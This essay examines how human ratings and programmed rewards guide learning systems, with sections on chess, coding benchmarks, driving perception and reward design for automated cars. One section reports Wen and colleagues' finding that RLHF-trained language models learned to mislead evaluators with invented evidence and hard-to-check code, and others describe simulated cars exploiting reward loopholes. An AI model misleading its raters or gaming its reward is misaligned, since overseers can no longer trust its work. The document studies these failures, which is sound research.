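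People's labels can disagree with a programmed reward even more than this. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen. The paper calls this noise, but random labels would contradict the reward about 50% of the time. With 100 comparisons, 60% is two standard deviations above that and might be chance. With 1,000, it would mean that raters consistently judged by something other than the programmed reward, or consistently misjudged it.

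### Answers that persuade

Most of these tasks are easy to follow. After five minutes of practice, a contractor knows that shooting an enemy ship is good, and anyone can see that a walker has fallen over. The clip usually contains the evidence a rater needs, but in a quiet chess position that evidence lies many moves ahead. So we can't infer from results on Atari and simulated walking how much worse a learner would do if its raters couldn't follow the play.

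In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied language models on two harder tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

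For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. They hired 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

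Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, imitation of human checks | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

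Random guessing between two answers is wrong half the time, so the freelancers in the top row ended up doing worse than chance. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes supporting one option but concluding with the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent and the invented evidence was more convincing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and tested them slightly more. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so students had to rely on their own three to five tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's wrong answer to the same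 problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test a student tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness as a check. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is close to the comparison that matters for the whole argument, because it gives the same kind of learner a better reward.

But the true measure for the reading task also came from people, since three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answers. The judgements that failed were made in three minutes by people who had no chance to read the passage properly. They were more like a chess player choosing a move with seconds left than one facing a position that nobody can understand.

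The programming result needs even more care because that model wasn't trained on human judgements. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough of them, so they wrote a program to imitate evaluators. It gave a reward of 1 if the model's code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But the program evaluated code badly because, like the students, it tested too little, and the model learned to exploit this.

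### Checking answers automatically

A full set of tests can serve as the reward from the start. Developers of language models have used this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, heavily in mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* links this kind of feedback to the strong results of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

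A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer the same question several times. It then turns each answer's reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training should encourage that answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works best on questions the model can sometimes solve.

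As in Go, the reward covers everything that led up to the result, so a model can also earn it with bad reasoning.

People still write many of the questions, reference answers and tests. Many tasks also have no such check, according to the survey. A piece of creative writing has no reference answer, and a long series of actions on a computer may have several acceptable outcomes. For such tasks, developers use reward models or other language models as judges, but these only approximate what people want.

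### Tests that reject correct work

Even in programming, writing a reliable check is hard. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real open-source projects that developers widely used to compare models. A model's code must pass every hidden test for a problem. These tests check that the problem is fixed and that the rest of the software still works. In 2024, expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, and kept those that seemed fair.

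OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem never mentioned. The remaining faulty problems had assorted faults.

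One problem asked for a program that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution would fail if its function had a different name.

The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so it overstates the fault rate for the whole set. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or one in six, and there may be more faulty ones among those that nobody re-examined. Checking problems that a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

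SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for measuring models after training, but the same faults would matter in a reward. An overly strict test would penalise a good solution and reward a model that happened to have memorised the expected name. OpenAI found signs of such memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

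OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks. A separate group of engineers, five for each task, identified 249.

The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. These were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Lenient tests are probably the more dangerous kind to use in a reward, because a learner can repeatedly earn reward for unfinished work, as Wen and colleagues' model did with the two simplest tests.

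## What people can perceive and rate in driving

Driving has no equivalent of a chess tablebase, so a rater who watches a car pull out in front of a van has to estimate how far away the van was, how fast it was approaching and when it would have arrived. Psychologists have measured how well people make these estimates, often by showing them approaching vehicles on film or in virtual reality.

### Noticing that a gap is closing

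An approaching object fills more and more of the viewer's field of view. This growth, called looming, seems to be the main signal that alerts human drivers to a collision, according to *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*. A car W metres wide at a distance of D metres spans an angle of about W/D radians. If the gap closes at v metres per second, the angle grows at about:

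W × v / D² radians per second

*The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* (Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer, 2014) concludes from laboratory, simulator and road studies that drivers can judge closing speed once the visual angle of the vehicle ahead grows faster than about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead, that means a closing speed of 0.7 metres per second, slower than walking. At 100 metres, it means about 17 metres per second, or 60 km/h, because the required speed rises with the square of the distance.

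Studies that reconstructed crashes have suggested a threshold about ten times larger. A driver approaching a stationary car at 108 km/h would notice the closing speed 4.5 seconds before impact under the lower threshold, but only 1.4 seconds before impact under the higher one. Mortimer and colleagues argue that the lower value is the true limit of perception. Drivers who crash may have been looking elsewhere, and people detect looming less well even slightly outside the centre of gaze (earlier work cited in DeLucia, Oberfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*).

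### Judging when a car will arrive

If a car approaches at a constant speed, the time to collision is its distance divided by its speed. Acceleration shortens that time, but people mostly fail to allow for it. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023) placed 20 people beside a virtual Berlin street. A car approached for 3.5 seconds and vanished, and participants pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. Some cars travelled at a constant 28 or 64 km/h. Others sped up from 10 to 28 km/h before vanishing, and participants knew that these cars would keep accelerating.

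Someone who ignores the acceleration will overestimate the time to collision by:

a × T² / (2v)

Here a is the acceleration, T is the true time remaining and v is the car's speed when it vanishes. In this experiment, a was 2 metres per second squared and v was 7.8 metres per second. The overestimate is 0.1 seconds when the car is one second away, 1.2 seconds at three seconds away and 3.2 seconds at five.

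Participants gave almost the same answers for an accelerating car as for a steady one at the same distance and speed, so they ignored the acceleration. This error is systematic, and it is dangerous because it makes the gap seem longer than it is.

Wessels and colleagues then told participants after each of 180 trials how early or late they had been. The average size of the error fell from 1.08 seconds to 0.57, then rose to 0.69 after the feedback stopped. But participants had only learned to press the button sooner for all distant cars, including those at constant speed, whose arrival times they now underestimated more. There was no control group, so practice alone might have produced the same change. The result is discouraging for anyone training raters, because feedback could reduce a rater's average error without helping the rater tell which of two gaps was safer.

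Telling people what they can't see works better. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, Wessels and Oberfeld (2024) tested a signal that showed only whether the vehicle was accelerating. It reduced pedestrians' overestimates of the time to collision.

Size also misleads people. In what DeLucia and colleagues call the size-arrival effect, observers think that a large, distant object will reach them before a small, near one that arrives first. Raters may therefore worry too much about lorries and too little about motorcycles. In laboratory experiments, observers also responded earlier to an approaching collision when they saw it from a lower eye height or a greater distance, so two raters could disagree about a manoeuvre because they watched it from different cameras.

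Solomon (1973), in *A remark on driver estimation of the time of collision*, wrote that drivers tend to underestimate the speed of slow oncoming cars and overestimate the speed of fast ones. In a test that mixed slow and fast cars, these errors could nearly cancel in the average, even if each one was large.

### What the car records

An automated car can use sensors instead of inferring all this from a growing image. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures closing speed directly. If a car's measured speed rises from 5.8 to 7.8 metres per second over one second, a program can subtract one number from the other to find the acceleration that Wessels and colleagues' participants missed.

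*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, for training and testing systems that turn camera images directly into a driving path. Eight cameras cover the full circle around the car and record ten images a second, while a person can look only one way at a time. The dataset also gives the car's position, velocity and acceleration four times a second.

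Distance is also uncertain in camera images, so Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public competition using this dataset, allows a wide margin of error along the direction of travel. A program that receives only video has much the same problem as a person watching it. Cars that measure distance and speed directly therefore have the greatest advantage over people.

### Acting in time and rating afterwards

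Drivers also have to act in time. *Driver Response Time to Cyclist Path Intrusions* reports a simulator experiment in which a cyclist moved into the path of 26 young drivers, and about a quarter of them hit the cyclist. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during each second of delay. A rater can spend ten minutes on a recording of the same event, so the crashes show little about how well those drivers would have rated it.

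Replay also helps with perception. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* recreated a test-track experiment in which the car ahead slows gently, at 0.7 metres per second squared, without brake lights. By the looming formula, the rate at which the car's image grows passes the 0.003 threshold after about 0.9 seconds if the car starts 20 metres ahead, and after about 3.2 seconds if it starts 40 metres ahead. A driver has to detect this growth as it happens, but a rater can compare two frames four seconds apart and see that, in the 40-metre case, the car looks 16% larger in the second.

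On this evidence, replay and measurements should change a rater's difficulties roughly as follows:

| Difficulty | With replay | With measurements on screen as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting too slowly | Gone | Gone |
| Looking the wrong way | Gone if a camera covered the spot | Easier still, because the screen can mark the object |
| Noticing a slow approach | Much easier | Gone |
| Allowing for acceleration | Probably little better | Gone if a program calculates the arrival time |
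| Knowing how others would have reacted | No better | No better |

The last difficulty, and the hardest to remove, is that a recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had taken a different path. Suppose a rater has to judge a path that would have cut in front of a van. In the recording, the van continues at full speed because the real car waited. If the car had cut in, the van's driver might have braked gently, braked hard or failed to notice. Any score for that path, whether from a rater or a program, therefore depends on a guess about what the driver would have done.

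### Agreement between raters

People agree fairly well about which traffic events look dangerous. Kruysse and Wijlhuizen (1992), in *Why are experts not better in judging the danger*, found that traffic engineers trained in road safety were no more reliable than lay people at judging filmed near-collisions. Both groups applied the same idea of danger, and their judgements were only weakly related to whether anyone had broken a traffic rule. The experts did not base their judgements on the features they called important. If that is true of raters in general, a reward built from experts' stated criteria could differ a good deal from one fitted to their ratings.

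Reliable raters may still share a blind spot, which may depend on where they live. In *Risk perception*, 800 people from several countries pressed a key whenever a situation on film felt risky. Participants from India saw little risk in some hazards that worried people from other regions, such as a stationary car on a highway. Venezuelans were better than others at spotting inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city. A company that hired all its raters in one place might take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

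Researchers also tend to discard the cases on which people disagree. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, two experts marked the moment just before each hazard developed, and the researchers dropped 7 of 42 clips because the experts agreed too little on them. This improves the test, but a learner on the road will also meet scenes like the ones dropped.

A single score per clip doesn't show how long the danger lasted. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short clips of motorway driving and rated the most dangerous moment in each. If the danger reaches 6 out of 10 for one second in one clip and for five seconds in another, both clips get a 6. A driving system trained on those ratings would get no reward for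 ending the danger sooner.

He and colleagues used ratings of whole clips to estimate how perceived risk changed within each clip. They assumed that each manoeuvre makes perceived risk rise quickly and fall slowly, and took the shape of that curve from a simulator experiment in which people continuously reported their sense of risk. They then calculated how large each rise had to be to produce the clip ratings. In nine simulator events they had set aside for testing, the estimated curves were typically within 0.3 points of the continuous reports on a ten-point scale. The method tracks how risky driving feels, but He and colleagues did not test whether perceived risk matched the chance of a crash.

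### Knowing how it ended

Raters judge the beginning of a clip differently once they have seen how it ends. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) compared risk ratings for driving videos that stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident with ratings for the same videos with the accident included. The average rating was 4.01 without the accident and 4.61 with it.

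Part of that rise is reasonable, since an accident is some evidence that the situation was dangerous. But a single outcome is weak evidence. A driver who takes a 1% risk of a crash avoids one 99 times in 100, and raters who know there was no crash may be too lenient each time. Silver and Sutton's advice to judge actions by their consequences works well with millions of outcomes, but a rater who sees only one can easily give it too much weight.

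Ratings in the same study depended more on how bad an accident would be than on how likely it seemed, though expected harm depends on both. Raters who focus mainly on severity could prefer a car that often scrapes its bumper to one that very rarely comes near a pedestrian. That preference would be a mistake if the frequent scrapes added up to more expected harm than the rare close passes.

### How Waymo's rater scores work

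Waymo's dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road or a person falling off a scooter. Events like these made up about 0.03% of the driving that the company searched. For each recording that they rate, Waymo's raters proceed as follows:

1. They watch the whole video, decide what the car should have done, and mark the earliest moment when the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond.
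2. A program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and narrows them down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. The raters choose three of these, including at least one good one, and compare each with what other road users did next.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can take off more when a path has several faults.

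The raters have a map and labels on every other road user, and they can move back and forth in time. A competing system receives only camera images up to the chosen moment, its own past motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. So the raters know more than the system they are judging, the opposite of the situation with the robot hand that fooled its raters. They also know what happened next, so they may mark down sensible caution. If a pedestrian at the kerb stays there, braking looks unnecessary and the system can lose a point.

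The score for a new path depends on how close it comes to the three rated ones. At three seconds, a fast-moving car may be up to 1 metre to the side of a rated path and 4 metres ahead or behind. At five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink by as much as half at low speeds. Within the limits, the new path receives the rated path's full score, s. Outside them, it receives:

s × 0.1^(r − 1)

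Here r is the larger of sideways distance divided by its limit and lengthwise distance divided by its limit. Suppose the best path has a score of 10. A system that is 1.2 metres to the side of that path at three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is within the limits at five seconds, it gets 10 for that point, and its average is 8.2. The calculation uses whichever rated path gives the highest score, and no result falls below 4.

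Because of that minimum, a path that raters gave 0 and a path far from all three both get 4. When the score serves as a reward, training therefore doesn't favour an unusual but harmless path over a crash. A good manoeuvre that nobody thought of also gets 4. If Go had used this scheme, with three moves chosen by experts, move 37 would probably have received the minimum.

The deductions are also debatable. Under the rules as written, a path with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complained in *DriveCritic* that outsiders could not tell what separated a 7 from an 8. Xu and colleagues do list the deductions, but they leave extra ones to the raters' discretion and do not report how often two raters agree.

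Developers already train on these scores. Xu and colleagues compare three systems built on the same language model. Poutine, which used the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the path actually driven, scored 7.56, and HMVLM, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 7.74. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain to its reward. But the systems also had different training data, and training on a score can be expected to raise it. No car drove any of these paths, so the comparison can't show whether Poutine is safer.

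The score was still in use in October 2026, when *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed results of 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published. Random rating errors should hardly affect such averages, since a typical error of one point on each of the 1,505 test recordings would shift the average by only about 0.03. Averaging would not reduce a bias that the raters share, such as disliking braking too much.

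### Wrong about risk, or a different preference

Song and colleagues looked at cases where people disagree with a programmed score called EPDMS. The score penalises collisions and traffic violations and gives credit for progress, comfort and staying in lane. A car fails the lane test if it is more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds. Trained human drivers averaged only about 0.9 out of 1, losing points mostly for leaving the lane centre and for slow progress.

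One of the researchers then compared human drivers' paths with computed alternatives, without labels showing which was which. In 663 pairs, one path had the better lane position and the other made more progress, and the researcher preferred the human path 92% of the time. Typically, the driver had moved over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. In another 503 pairs, the paths differed only in progress, and the researcher preferred the human one 60% of the time. The pairs came from scenes where human drivers had scored badly, so they don't show how often the program goes wrong in general. One person's choices also can't show whether other people would agree, and the researcher discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) later removed more ambiguous pairs and used the remaining 862 to test other driving scores.

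In the stopped-vehicle case, the program correctly records that the car was off centre, but the annotator thinks this doesn't matter. The disagreement is about what counts as good driving, so better sensors would not settle it. If the annotator had instead said that the car left a metre of space when it left 30 centimetres, a measurement would have corrected the mistake.

Comfort, courtesy and predictability combine facts and preferences in a similar way. A sensor can record how hard a car brakes, but only passengers can report whether the braking made them feel sick. A pedestrian can say whether it was clear that the car would stop. Someone rating a video would struggle to judge either, because they felt no braking and were not standing in the road. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis partly because it is subjective and hard to judge by looking.

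A passenger who says "that felt dangerous" may be wrong about the danger but still have been frightened. Designers can separate the two by asking the passenger how likely a collision was and, separately, whether the ride was frightening. Measurements and repeated trials can check the first answer, while the passenger is a better source than the car for the second. A company may reasonably want its cars not to frighten people even when the driving is safe.

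Pooling ratings reduces random errors about risk, but it can fail for preferences. If half the passengers like to follow one second behind the car in front and half like three seconds, an average of two seconds may please nobody. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) asked nine people to label 50 cases from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom an automated car should spare. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, about the same as among raters of simulated walkers. But a majority vote on whom to spare doesn't correct anyone's error, and the study instead built a separate reward model for each person.

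*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used people's feedback to train a path planner to drive in a style it calls "aggressive". It lists subjective and inconsistent annotations as a limitation, and proposes collecting preferences from the moments when a human driver takes over from the car. Takeovers are easy to record, but one could mean that the car was about to hit something, that the driver wrongly thought so, or that the driver was tired of waiting behind a bus.

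## Programmed rewards for driving and the record on the road

Traffic law provides no final score for a journey, so anyone who trains a car on a programmed reward has to choose what to measure and how many points each thing is worth. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the objectives conflict and that driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road.

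### Checking a reward before using it

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They proposed eight checks, most of which need no training run.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as steering straight, instead of for results |
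| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from almost everyone |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Trained cars behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about, such as comfort |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice |
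| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until one particular learner drove well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as when a drive ends |

Failing one of the top four is a definite fault, while failing one of the bottom four is a warning.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could work out both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. On a one-kilometre route, it works out like this:

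| Item | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, 1 point per metre | 500 | 0 |
| Speed gained, 0.05 per km/h | 3 | 0 |
| Total collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 |

A completed trip scores 1,003. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points per crash, which cancels ten kilometres of driving, lowers the score for the halfway crash to −9,499. Even then, a car scores more by driving than by staying parked if it crashes a little less than once every 10 kilometres, because 9.5 completed trips offset each such crash.

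The same weighting can also give a higher score to the more dangerous of two moving cars. Suppose one car averages 60 km/h and crashes every 1,000 kilometres, while another averages 50 km/h and crashes every million kilometres. If only distance and crashes count, the fast car earns 60,000 points an hour and loses an average of 600 to crashes, leaving 59,400. The slow car earns 50,000 and loses half a point. The slow car would score higher only if the penalty for a crash exceeded about 167,000 points.

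Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that none of the nine published rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver has. They argue that the penalty for crashing can start low and rise to its proper value as the car improves. This is their answer to a defence that designers might give for low penalties, that a car punished heavily for crashing while it is still a beginner learns to stay parked.

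Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded particular ways of driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. These rewards reflect people's habits of thought, as the contractors' preference for Pong players who hit the ball did, but here a programmer writes those habits into the reward in advance. All eight research teams that described their design process had also adjusted the reward by trial and error until they liked the result, so they too relied on human judgement to choose the weights.

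Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, because governments already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of death would cost about 13 cents a mile. A designer could weigh that against fuel and passengers' time, but someone would still have to set a dollar value on frightening a cyclist.

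### Self-play on simulated roads

In the largest test of a programmed reward for driving, researchers at Apple put up to 150 road users on a simulated map and gave each a destination (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). One neural network controlled all of them and trained without any records of human driving.

Each road user earned points for reaching waypoints and its destination, making progress, and staying aligned with its lane and near the lane's centre. It lost points for colliding (more at high speed), leaving the road, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, accelerating harshly and taking time. The researchers call this reward minimalistic, but rewarding road users for keeping to the lane centre is the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues warn about.

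The simulator gave each road user its own random weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each one had access to its own weights but not the others', so the network had to learn to handle other drivers without information about their goals.

A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, at less than $5 per million kilometres. Most driving is uneventful and a trained network learns almost nothing from it, so the training discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

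Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network on three benchmarks without further training. It beat the best specialised system on each one, including two built from recordings of real traffic. On one of those, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers examined every collision and judged their own car at fault in five. In the others, another simulated car had made the collision unavoidable, or theirs was already in a collision when the scenario started, typically with a pedestrian. They were judging their own system, but they published videos of the failures.

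The benchmarks also differ in what they count as good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark leaves red lights out of its score and strongly rewards progress, so running one can raise the score.

In a separate long test, the simulated cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures are hard to compare because all the other road users in the test were copies of the same network, with their weights set to put safety first. The network also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of extracting them from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can claim the method works in the physical world until someone has transferred it there.

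Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. On CARLA's official test routes, their better-scoring model got 30 points out of 100, while the Apple network got 93. Their models were about a tenth of the size and had much less training, none of it on CARLA's maps. But the researchers also traced many failures to the reward.

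Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defined a violation differently from the simulator. The reward had no penalty for passing a stop sign, and the cars usually stopped at one only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car created a dangerous situation.

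The Tartu reward also fails the parked-car test. In the evaluation setting, a collision at 36 km/h subtracted 2 points and each waypoint added 0.25. With a waypoint every five seconds, a car that drives for two minutes and then crashes earns 6 points and loses 2, while a parked car scores zero on both. Yet the larger of the two models hit other vehicles about as rarely as the Apple network did. A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked can still produce a fairly safe car if the car can also reach its waypoints without crashing. The low penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, as they do for the fast and slow cars above.

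### Other drivers' habits

In Go, a move that beats every opponent is good, however strange it looks, but a driver has to drive the way other people expect. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. Copies of a single network might learn a rule that the longer vehicle goes first, and would then never collide with each other. But a person who expects the first car to arrive to go first could drive into one of them.

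Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call such rules "alien" conventions in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They added a term to a simple reward that keeps the learner close to recorded human behaviour. Thirty minutes of human driving data were enough for the learner to coordinate with recorded drivers it had not trained on, whereas comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much. *SPACeR* (2025) has a similar aim, but uses a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward.

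More practice alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars in self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them among copies of themselves and among cars that follow a standard traffic formula. The cars still performed differently in the two settings, under both a simple reward and a more detailed one. The paper credits the Apple team's random weights with producing more adaptable drivers. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among other simulated traffic, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

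People are therefore useful here as evidence of what other drivers will expect, even if they drive less well than the machine.

### Imitation plus a penalty for danger

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined human driving and a programmed reward at Waymo, using over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their training increases the sum of two quantities:

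expected total reward + λ × average log p(human's action | situation)

The second quantity makes the policy more likely to do what the human driver did, and λ sets its weight. Both quantities guide the car in familiar situations, but the reward has most of the influence in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

The reward depends only on the car's distance from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from both, and −0.6 at 40 centimetres from another vehicle. The car has to learn everything else about good driving by imitation.

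Lu and colleagues ranked ten-second stretches of driving by how likely a planning program was to crash or nearly crash in them. They trained four methods on the hardest 10% and counted how often the simulated car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all stretches | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
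| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest situations, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Over all stretches it did slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be noise, and it covered noticeably less distance. The car trained on the reward alone accelerated abruptly, swerved more and travelled less than three quarters of the distance. A reward that measures only danger does little to encourage progress, but Lu and colleagues found that adding a small bonus for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

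The other vehicles in this simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined method, the car had departed from what the human driver did and a replayed vehicle ran into it. The same was true of 6 of 40 sampled failures by imitation. A real driver might have braked in many of those cases, so the simulation probably understates how well the combined method would do.

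### Preferences, with and without people

Newer systems often train on preferences without a separate reward model. They compare the policy with a frozen earlier version, called the reference policy. For each path, they divide the policy's probability of choosing it by the reference policy's probability, and put the logarithm of that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. If both paths started at 10%, and training moves the preferred path to 15% and the other to 5%, the two logarithms differ by 1.1. With no further scaling, the formula then gives a 75% chance that a rater picks the preferred path.

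The preferences don't have to come from people. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method in which a model that handles images and text chooses between drives to reduce the need for human annotation. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses rule-based scores as the signal for its preference training. The resulting preferences have the same format as human judgements, but they come from programmed rules and reflect any errors in those rules.

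People's own choices are most useful where drivers legitimately differ. *Drive My Way* (2026) fitted a policy to individual drivers, some of whom accelerated harder while others left longer gaps. Evaluators could consistently recognise which habits the car was following. A competing method that adjusted the weights on several objectives matched the drivers less well, especially those not in its training data.

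*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, notes that human labels depend on the instructions given to raters, and that a car trained on a programmed reward can learn to exploit the metric's thresholds. Under the lane rule that Song and colleagues criticised, for instance, a car could drive 49 centimetres off centre indefinitely without losing a point.

A fair comparison would require training the same planner twice and changing only whether people or a program labelled the paths, as in the Atari experiments. Comparing Waymo's rater-trained entrant with its rivals is not a fair test, because their training data also differed. Driving also has no hidden score for judging the two planners, and using either raters' opinions or a programmed metric would favour the planner trained on that measure.

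### The human driver as a standard

Regulators and companies also use people as a standard of performance, so they have to describe how a person would have driven. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, refers to a "competent and careful" human driver. Its guidance describes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

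Suppose a car ahead in the next lane, travelling 10 metres per second slower, starts to move across. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver begins braking, by another 5.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and by a further 3.9 metres before the speeds match. The driver avoids a collision if the gap was more than about 21 metres when the other car visibly left its usual path.

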